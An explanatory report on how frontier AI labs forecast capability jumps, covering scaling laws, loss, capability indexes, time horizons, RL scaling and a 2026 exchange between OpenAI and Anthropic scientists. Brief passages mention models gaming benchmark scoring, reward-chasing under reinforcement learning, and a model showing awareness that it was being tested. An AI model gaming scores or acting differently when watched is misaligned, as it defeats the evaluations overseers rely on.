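# Forecasting the capability jumps a frontier AI lab can expect from its next generation of models

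## What is a capability jump, and what is a lab trying to forecast?

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose AI models are among the most capable in existence. These labs mainly produce large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks on a computer. Labs release these models in generations. Each generation is a set of models built on either a new base model, which is the product of the first stage of training, or a major change in how the lab trains a base model further. A capability jump is the change in what a lab's best model can do from one generation to the next. Forecasters call a jump "above trend" when it is larger than they predicted by extrapolating from earlier models.

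Labs want to forecast these jumps because they do most of their spending before they can test the model, including paying for the computer that trains it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) describes the process in simplified form. A lab builds a large computer, trains a model on a huge dataset, and then applies further techniques to bring out what the model can do.

### How a lab makes a generation

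Researchers first try a change to a model's design, data or training procedure on a small model, where a test takes little compute, and keep the change if it helps. Most of this happens in private, but the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware, gives some idea of it. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, according to The Decoder, in *METR introduces a new metric*. This took 82 documented improvements, averaging a little over 4% each. Two of the most active contributors said that most of their time had gone into ideas that did not work.

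The ideas that survive go into the recipe for pretraining, the first stage of training proper. A lab feeds the model text and code, cut into tokens (pieces about the size of a short word). At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which is good at continuing a text but not yet much use as an assistant.

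Next comes reinforcement learning (RL). The lab gives the model problems, scores its attempts, and adjusts it to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. OpenAI regards this as drawing out abilities the model already gained in pretraining, though it acknowledges that newer methods blur the line between the phases. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, came from this kind of training. A lab can also train the same base model further several times, so a new generation does not always need a new base model.

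Staff then test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers, and look for dangerous abilities. Outside groups sometimes take part, including METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. For one of its measurements, METR lets a model attempt each task six times, about a thousand runs in all. In theory that takes a day, but according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks and human reviewers have to check for runs in which the model gamed the scoring.

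The lab's own employees may already be working with the model. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that in informal polls and interviews by METR in 2026, Anthropic staff using the company's strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, on average. That estimate may be unreliable. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Daniel Filan recalled an earlier METR study in which software developers were bad at judging how much AI had helped them. But even a much smaller gain would matter, because these people are running the small experiments for the next generation.

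The last stage, release, can happen in steps. According to Data Science Dojo, Anthropic gave a limited group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the general public got a model of that level in June.

### Loss, the capability index and the time horizon

Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. Take a test text of N tokens and write pᵢ for the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came in position i. Then

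L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N), and perplexity = e^L.

A lower loss is better. OpenAI reports that GPT-4, its 2023 model, had a loss of about 0.91 on a test set taken from the company's own code. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the correct tokens was about 40% (e^-0.91). A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0, but no model can reach that on real text, because people do not write predictably enough. Two losses are comparable only if both come from the same test text.

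A capability index combines many benchmarks in one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research group Epoch AI, which applies the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The difficulty it has to solve is that nobody has run every model on every benchmark, and that the benchmarks differ in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows a solution from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

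score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the C, D and α values together from the known scores, then rescales the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has a capability of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks, so values from the two indexes are not interchangeable.

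A 20-point gain can look very different on two benchmarks that Epoch AI places at the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, the formula gives a model at 130 about 23% and a model at 150 about 59%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same two models should get about 4% and 72%. The gain looks like solid improvement on WeirdML but like a change from near-total failure to success on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI's *FAQ* stresses that only differences between index values are meaningful, not the absolute values. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

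A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure at METR to express AI ability in human terms. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon. David Rein, a METR researcher, gave Filan examples of tasks of different lengths. Picking out the file most likely to contain a password takes a person a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a small data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network after someone has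 scrambled part of it takes an engineer about eight hours.

METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon it estimates at about 2 hours 17 minutes. That figure refers to how long tasks take a person, and models usually finish much faster. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it did not have an even chance on every two-hour task.

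Time horizons have grown so fast that they have become hard to measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026. But METR's confidence interval for that last figure ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks METR had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a November 2026 update based on longer tasks. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), although they still do worse than people on open-ended tasks that call for judgment.

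None of these scales is a definitive measure of how big a jump was. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which one more degree is always the same amount hotter, so any claim about a big leap or a small increment depends on the measure. Epoch AI is more optimistic about its index, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The WeirdML and ARC-AGI figures suggest that Lewis is right that the same jump can look big on one measure and small on another. His objection matters less for a forecast that names its measure in advance, because anyone can check whether the next model scored 155 or 165.

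### Three different forecasts

The easiest forecast to state is how much the next model will improve on a continuous measure, such as how far the loss will fall or how many points the index will rise. A lab needs this forecast to plan its computing budget. If a much larger pretraining run is expected to bring only a small gain, the same computers may be more useful for RL or small experiments.

Forecasting which new abilities will come with the step is a separate problem. OpenAI says nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which level of loss, and it expects more to appear without knowing what they will be. Safety staff need this forecast most, because safeguards and tests for a dangerous ability take time to build. When Anthropic finished its latest model, it judged the abilities in biology and cybersecurity serious enough to release the model in two versions. According to the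 system card, Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is for a small number of trusted partners. Product plans depend on the same forecast. Anthropic sold Fable 5 as part of a new tier above Opus, previously its top line, at twice the price of Opus 4.8.

A lab also tries to forecast the arrival of new methods, which can upset the other two forecasts. Reasoning models are the clearest recent case. OpenAI notes that writing out intermediate steps does not lower a model's loss at all, yet it raised ability drastically, so a forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed the gain. By Epoch AI's count, the best models without this method improved by about 6 points a year on the index. At that rate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 would have led to a top score of about 137 in August 2025,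 but GPT-5 scored 150. A lab would like to know when the next such method will arrive and whether the lab itself will find it, because that determines how many researchers and how much computing power to put into work that may yield nothing.

### Major releases and version numbers

A major release is one that users and researchers come to treat as a break from earlier models, a judgment they can make only afterwards. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024, and Epoch AI now dates the start of a faster trend, 14 points a year, to those models. A careful observer could have seen on release day that o1-mini was well ahead of earlier models, but nobody could have known that the rate of progress had changed until later models came out.

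The name on the box is a poor guide, because the lab's marketing staff can choose it for reasons that have little to do with the size of the step. Epoch AI's scores for some of OpenAI's models show how loosely the two are connected:

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
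| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 |

GPT-4.5 scored 5 points below a model that OpenAI had released two months earlier. GPT-5 had a new whole version number but scored 2.5 points above o3-pro, whose 90% interval extends to 151.3, so the two may have been equally good on this index. The step from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 was larger, at 3.7 points. Anthropic likewise gave Claude Sonnet 5 a new whole number in June 2026, but stated in its *System Card* (2026) that the model "does not advance our capability frontier", because Anthropic already had stronger models.

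### What a lab knows at each stage

Before pretraining, a lab can forecast only by extrapolating. It can fit formulas to its small runs to predict the loss of a larger one, and it can extend the trend in its index scores. Labs do this routinely. For example, the internal data that Anthropic gave METR access to in 2026 included forecasts of future models' scores.

During pretraining, staff can measure the loss they had predicted and watch it fall, so they will know fairly early if something has gone wrong. They still do not know what the model will be able to do after further training, and some abilities go unnoticed until someone thinks to test for them. OpenAI's staff had been giving their models unsolved math problems for more than a year when a newer model began to solve them one after another.

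After the RL stage, the lab can test the model, so it remains uncertain only about what the tests don't cover. Outsiders stay just as uncertain until release, which may be months later. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had released none of them by early November, when METR published its review of the company. Unreleased models also affect estimates of how fast the company is progressing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including them raises the estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress since October 2025 from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

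Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that most of the research happens inside the labs, so people outside have trouble seeing how fast it moves. METR's reviewers had eleven weeks of access, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its conclusions without most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

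## How accurately can a lab predict the result of a training run before it starts?

Pretraining loss is the easiest thing for a lab to forecast about its next generation of models. The clearest public evidence comes from Marin, a project that trains language models in the open. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the documentation for one model in a 2026 series called Delphi, reports that the team published a forecast for the largest model in the series before training it. That model has 25 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and its final loss came within 0.2% of the forecast. Making the forecast took 1/300 of the compute used for the run itself. Forecasts of benchmark scores and of the RL stage are less accurate or don't extrapolate as far.

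### Fitting a curve to small runs

The lab first fixes a recipe: the training data, the model's architecture (its internal design), and rules for settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. It then trains a ladder of small models, each rung with several times the compute of the one below. Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations, which is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. At each rung the lab tries several ways of dividing the compute between a bigger model and more text, and keeps the lowest loss. Then it fits the formula

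L(C) = L_floor + a · C^(−b)

to the results. C is the compute, and a and b are constants that the fit supplies. L_floor is the loss that would remain however much compute the lab used. To get the forecast, the lab puts the compute of the planned run into the formula.

Suppose three small runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and reach losses of 1.200, 1.077 and 0.979. The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.123 and the second by 0.098, about 0.8 times as much. If that pattern holds, the next three tenfold increases will lower it by about 0.078, 0.062 and 0.049, so a run of 100,000 units will end at a loss of about 0.79. The fitted formula for the loss is 0.60 + 0.60 · C^(−0.10), where C is the compute used.

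The trouble is that other floors fit these three points nearly as well:

| Assumed floor | Best value of b | Largest miss on the three small runs | Forecast at 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.72 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | under 0.001 | 0.79 |
| 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.002 | 0.82 |

Two runs that differ only in their random starting point can end a few thousandths apart, so these small runs are too noisy to distinguish a floor of 0.60 from one of 0.70. If the middle run had ended at 1.078 instead of 1.077, the best-fitting floor would have dropped by about 0.04. But the forecast would have moved by less than 0.01, because a and b would also have changed, canceling most of the difference.

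That cancelling gets weaker with distance. At 1,000 units the curves with floors of 0.60 and 0.70 differ by less than 0.01, but at 100,000 they differ by almost 0.03. On the lower curve, a run needs only about a quarter of the 100,000 units to reach the loss that the higher curve gives for all of them. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows the same widening with simulated runs, even though the floor was fixed in advance. Having to estimate the floor adds to the uncertainty.

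Real ladders have this problem too. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the curve to several separate samples of 128 small runs each. The fits agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. Uncertainty about the floor can reverse a practical decision. The team compared two designs that put a component called a normalization layer in different places. When each design had its own floor, the older one seemed to win eventually, at sizes beyond any they had tested. When both shared a floor, the newer one stayed ahead. The team trusted the comparison near the data, which favoured the newer design. Even OpenAI, which has far larger runs to fit, says it does not know the floor for its own test set.

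### From the first scaling laws to GPT-4

The early formula had no floor. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell with compute C as C^(−0.05), with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. At that rate, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds that nearly all the later studies it surveys get an exponent of about 0.05 when they leave the floor out. The invented runs above give 0.04 without a floor and 0.10 with one, so readers need to know which formula produced a published exponent to interpret it.

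Kaplan's team also concluded that a lab with more compute should spend most of it on a larger model and relatively little on more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann's team at DeepMind, overturned that advice. The team trained over 400 models and found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which has 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text and beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

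Later researchers traced the disagreement to details of method, including how to count parameters and whether to tune the settings separately at each model size. These details matter most for the small models that make up a ladder. A lab could therefore have forecast Gopher's loss correctly without realizing that the same money could have trained a better model.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecast by a frontier lab. OpenAI fitted the formula with a floor to small models trained with the same methods, then extrapolated to GPT-4's loss on the company's own code. According to the report, none of the small models used more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the gap for the loss forecast was a factor of 10,000. Staff made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using its partial results. OpenAI calls the accuracy high and shows GPT-4 on the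 fitted curve, but gives no error figure. Labs have little reason to publish a forecast that failed, so Marin's forecast is stronger evidence because the team publicly committed to a number in advance.

### Carrying the settings upward

The smooth curve appears only if every model in the series is trained with good settings, and the best settings change with model size. A run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to tune extensively, which OpenAI gave as its main reason for wanting predictable training methods.

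Labs have two ways around this. They can rescale the model's starting values and learning rates according to its size, so that the setting that works best on a small model also works best on a large one. Or they can find the best setting at several small sizes, fit a formula to the results, and extrapolate the setting as they do the loss. Marin combines the two by rescaling for size and then multiplying the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is a reference of 2.5 billion. For the 600 billion tokens of the largest Delphi run, this reduces the learning rate to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be.

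The search on the small models has to be thorough. Lourie and colleagues tried 4, 16, 64 and 256 combinations of settings at each model size, using models of 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 combinations they saw no scaling law at all. With 64 it was visible but extrapolated poorly, and only 256 gave an accurate one. Good settings are easier to find for larger models. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, against 28% at 134 million. A lab can therefore do its searching on small models, which take much less compute to train. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million, if the training text grows in step with the model.

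Poor settings can also make the forecast inaccurate. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes a test of a 2-billion-parameter model at four learning rates. The researchers fitted a curve to the loss over the first 120 billion tokens and used it to predict the loss at about 200 billion. The predictions were close for three of the rates. The fourth was much too low, and the model was still changing too slowly for its early loss curve to indicate its later loss.

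When the settings do scale properly, a lab can forecast the whole course of a run, not just its end. In *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras scaled width, depth, learning rate and two other settings together. After a simple normalization, the loss curves of models of different sizes fell on a single curve. Staff could compare a large run with that curve during training. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) finds that a lab without such a curve can generally estimate the final loss about a third of the way through training, which is late but still leaves time to stop the run.

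### How large the errors on loss are

GPT-4's loss of 0.91 was about 8% lower than the 0.99 that OpenAI gives for GPT-3.5. An error of 0.2% is much smaller than that drop.

Most other recent tests had errors well under 2%. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes a law that includes the learning rate and the batch size (how much text the model processes per step). The researchers froze the law's fitted constants, then trained models with larger budgets. Every loss was within 0.5% of the prediction, and the mean error was 0.32%. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used published records of old training runs, fitting formulas to 221 runs of models with up to 4 billion parameters and predicting the results of 24 larger ones. The mean error was 1.34% for a power law, which is a straight line on a log-log plot, and 0.79% for a formula that lets that line bend. This test is weaker than Marin's because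 the results already existed, but it suggests that the choice of formula can account for about 40% of the error.

Very small models and reused text make prediction harder. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the law to runs that go over the same text many times. The researchers fitted the law on models of 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of models up to 20 times larger. The typical error was 0.079 in the logarithm of the loss, or about 8%, compared with 0.048 on the runs used for the fit. They describe this as a clean transfer, and it may be accurate enough for deciding how much text to reuse. But the error is as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a lab could not use the prediction to judge whether a new generation was worth its price.

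Marin has also tried a mixture of experts, an architecture that uses only part of its parameters for any one token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team forecast a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time, and that the actual loss was lower. The result was good for Marin, but the forecast was still inaccurate.

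### Benchmark scores

A benchmark score is closer than loss to what a lab wants to know, but it is harder to extrapolate because it only ranges from the level of guessing to 100%, and small models often score no better than guessing. In Marin's series, accuracy stays near chance below about 10^21 operations, even though the models give steadily higher probability to the right answers. A curve fitted to accuracy alone would show no improvement until the larger models in the series.

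The usual remedy is to forecast in two steps. The lab first extrapolates something smooth, such as the probability of the correct answer, and then converts it to accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to other models. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used this method with a ladder to forecast models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, with an average error of about 4 percentage points across its tasks. An error of that size is small enough to recognize a big jump, such as GPT-4's 16-point gain over GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, but too large to choose between two recipes that differ by a point or two.

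OpenAI extrapolated more directly when it forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It divided the problems into six groups by difficulty and fitted

−(average of log pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

to models with at least 1,000 times less compute. The forecasts for most groups were very accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The method needs every small model to solve a problem at least occasionally, so it cannot cover the problems that only the new model can solve, which are the ones that would reveal a new ability.

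These successes may not be typical. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined existing data on how task performance varies with loss and found a close fit to a simple scaling law only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to the setup could completely alter the trend. One explanation, proposed in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), is that the average loss discards too much information. A model's loss on the few tokens that matter for algebra barely affects an average taken over millions of others.

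Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They show a model an expert's written solution to a problem, rather than asking it to solve the problem, and record how well it predicts each token, for instance how often it ranks the expert's token first or how uncertain it is. They give some tokens, such as rare ones, more weight. A model that cannot yet solve the problem may still predict the solution well, so these metrics change long before the score does.

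They tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints (copies saved during training). Using checkpoints up to step 80,000, they forecast its accuracy on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further on. These were the typical errors:

| What the forecast extrapolated from | Typical error in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Proxy metric | 2.4 |
| Compute | 5.5 |
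| Loss on general web text | 5.9 |

Halving the error is a gain, but all the checkpoints came from one run of one 7-billion-parameter model, so a lab could use the method in this form only after starting its large run. Patel and colleagues leave open whether fits from small models hold for large ones.

The metrics may be more useful earlier, for choosing what to train. With proxy models of as few as 4 million parameters, the best metric correctly predicted which of two training datasets was better more than 85% of the time, using about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the larger models being predicted. Those larger models had a billion parameters and were tested on fairly simple multiple-choice questions.

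### The reinforcement learning stage

Labs have increased RL compute very quickly, more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and until 2025 they had no published formula for what the money would buy. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, supplied one after experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one hour on one AI chip). They measured the share of held-out math problems that a model solved, R, and fitted

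R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the upper limit it approaches during the run. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises.

The largest test was a 100,000 GPU-hour training run of a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 0.645 and closely matched the rest of the run. A power law of the kind that works for pretraining, fitted to nearly the same data, gave a ceiling of 1.0, although the run was levelling off near 0.65. Based on three repeats of a smaller run, the error on the ceiling was about 0.02.

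Those errors are small, but the forecasts did not extend far. The fit used half of the run it forecast, and a test on a larger model extrapolated from 16,000 to 45,000 hours, a factor of less than three. Pretraining forecasts extrapolate by factors of hundreds or thousands. The RL formula also holds only for a fixed starting model and fixed training data. When the same team applied its recipe to the larger model, the ceiling rose from 0.61 to 0.71. A lab with a new base model therefore needs a new curve, and has to complete a substantial part of the RL run to get it.

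Short tests can also point to the wrong recipe. Khatri and colleagues compared runs that limited the model to about 14,000 tokens per problem with runs that allowed 32,000. Their fitted values imply that after 5,000 GPU-hours the shorter-limit runs had made 79% of their possible gain and the longer-limit runs only 18%. But the longer-limit runs had a higher ceiling, 0.645 against 0.61, and eventually overtook the others. Other recipes broke down during training, including the team's own starting recipe, which became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. A forecast from its early results would have missed that failure.

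The measured quantity is also narrow because it comes from problems of the same kind as the training problems. In runs with small batches, the pass rate on these problems kept improving after scores on outside benchmarks had stalled. Patel and colleagues have since tested their proxy metrics on the later training of the reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B. Extrapolating the metrics to nearly twice the compute on five hard benchmarks gave an average error of about 4% of the metric's range. They used harder problems than Khatri, but they predicted the proxy rather than the score and extrapolated no further.

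### What the forecast takes for granted

Every accurate loss forecast above depends on the large run using the same data and architecture as the small models and running into no new problems.

New data changes the curve. Kaplan and colleagues warned that some of their constants depended on how they split the text into tokens and had no deeper meaning. New data also breaks the link between loss and ability, which Lourie and colleagues regard as reliable only while the pretraining data stays fixed. Their small-scale method is meant for improving a model's design, and they say that choosing data probably needs other techniques.

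When a lab changes the architecture, the old constants no longer apply, and it has to train a new ladder of small runs. This is usually feasible because the small runs take little compute. The rules for choosing training settings may also need revising, because a design that is hard to tune can look worse on the ladder than it is.

Instability is the hardest problem to check for in advance, because it may appear only at full size. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model mostly reused a recipe that had worked well at 8 billion. According to Marin's retrospective, the loss became unstable after 70,000 to 80,000 steps. No curve fitted to the smaller models had shown any sign of this, and the team had to change its approach partway through the run to fix it.

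A frontier lab may change all of this at once between generations, with new data, a new architecture and its largest run yet. The previous generation's curve then describes a model the lab will not build. The lab can still use it as a baseline to estimate what the old recipe would achieve with the new computer, and the new recipe should do better. The lab can't make a precise forecast until it has settled the new recipe and trained a ladder of smaller models with it, and by then it has usually paid for much of the computer.

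## Does a lower loss tell a lab what the model will be able to do?

Suppose a lab has settled its recipe and used its ladder of small models to forecast the loss of its next base model to within half a percent. Its staff still have to work out what a model with that loss will be able to do, such as whether it will find security holes in software or settle open problems in mathematics. Labs had long kept their loss figures secret, so outsiders could say little about how loss relates to ability. In late 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic published their companies' figures within two weeks of each other and drew different conclusions from them.

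### Pachocki's claim

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post in which OpenAI disclosed its models' losses. He describes pretraining as training a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. He thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining.

His evidence is the company's own models. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples. For later models, he gives losses on the same set of OpenAI's code. The middle column converts each loss into the average probability (geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token.

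| Loss | Probability of the correct token | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| about 0.76 | 47% | New results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

The probability rose by only ten percentage points between the model behind the original ChatGPT and one that produces new mathematics. Nobody could have predicted the mathematics from that rise, as Pachocki admits. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them. OpenAI's unreleased November model was close to that range, with a loss of 0.732, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

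Pachocki is therefore confident that new abilities will appear as loss falls, but he has no forecast of which ones. His confidence rests on a handful of cases, and he matched each ability to its loss after the ability had appeared. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the lower loss caused the jump in mathematics, because everything about these models keeps improving and any two improving quantities will look related. He also points out that OpenAI's loss hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI released its reasoning models in that period.

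### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, answered on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and praised OpenAI for publishing its curve. He then set losses beside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Whose loss scale | Loss | AECI |
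|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so a reader can compare losses only within one company's rows.

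GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have practically the same loss, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o because of reinforcement learning. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4.5 fits Pachocki's view least well, because it had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points worse.

Epoch AI's public index gives o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 scores within two points of Anthropic's, so these results do not depend on Anthropic having designed its own index.

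Pachocki had already conceded that loss misses gains of this kind. He and Kaplan disagree mostly about how labs should use it. Pachocki wants labs to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replies that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o3.

He also thinks labs could easily game such a limit. A lab could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or add a second training objective. Either change could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Customers would not notice, because they don't pay for a low loss. To get a worse index score, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. Loss figures have been fairly reliable for forecasting partly because researchers used them privately to choose between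 recipes, and they may become less useful once a regulator or a rival lab holds a company to them.

Kaplan's remaining worry is that labs under a cap would take smaller base models and apply more reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. He offers some evidence that larger base models behave better. In Anthropic's automated audits, where a lower score means less misbehaviour, the company's Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79, and Fable 5.2, the strongest of the four, 2.67. He rightly calls this evidence preliminary, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested.

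### What loss still forecasts

Kaplan's table also contains evidence that a lower loss goes with a higher score when later training is about the same. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, so their later training was roughly similar. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower, and it scored 10 points higher. By comparison, reasoning training added 15.5 points in o1 and 22 in o3 with almost no change in loss.

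Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's summary that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". In early 2025, a lab with a new base model that had a loss of 0.88 on OpenAI's scale could reasonably have expected to beat GPT-4o's 127, but it could not have told from the loss whether the finished model would land near 137 or above 149.

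Anthropic's 2026 models allow a closer test, because the company built them within a few months of one another. 机器之心 gives both figures for seven of them:

| Model | Loss | AECI | AECI on a straight line from Fable 5 to the November model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June) | 0.250 | 169.9 | (starting point) |
| Fable 5.1 (August) | 0.248 | 174.6 | 171.2 |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | 0.243 | 177.4 | 174.5 |
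| Internal model (August) | 0.238 | 175.8 | 177.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 | 178.4 |
| Internal model (September) | 0.231 | 181.8 | 182.4 |
| Internal model (November) | 0.225 | 186.3 | (end point) |

The line rises about 6.6 index points for every 0.01 drop in loss, and it misses the five models in between by 0.6 to 3.4 points. Models with lower loss scored higher, except that the August internal model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points worse. A half-percent error in the loss forecast would shift the index forecast by less than one point, so within this group most of the uncertainty comes from converting loss to index points.

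The same line predicts scores poorly outside the group. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's loss of 0.279, it predicts about 151, but the model scored 140.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same loss and scored 130, 21 points below the line. Anthropic made many changes to its later training between those models and Fable 5, and each one changed how loss converts to score. The good fit for 2026 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because I fitted the line to known results, and a line through the models' dates might have fit about as well.

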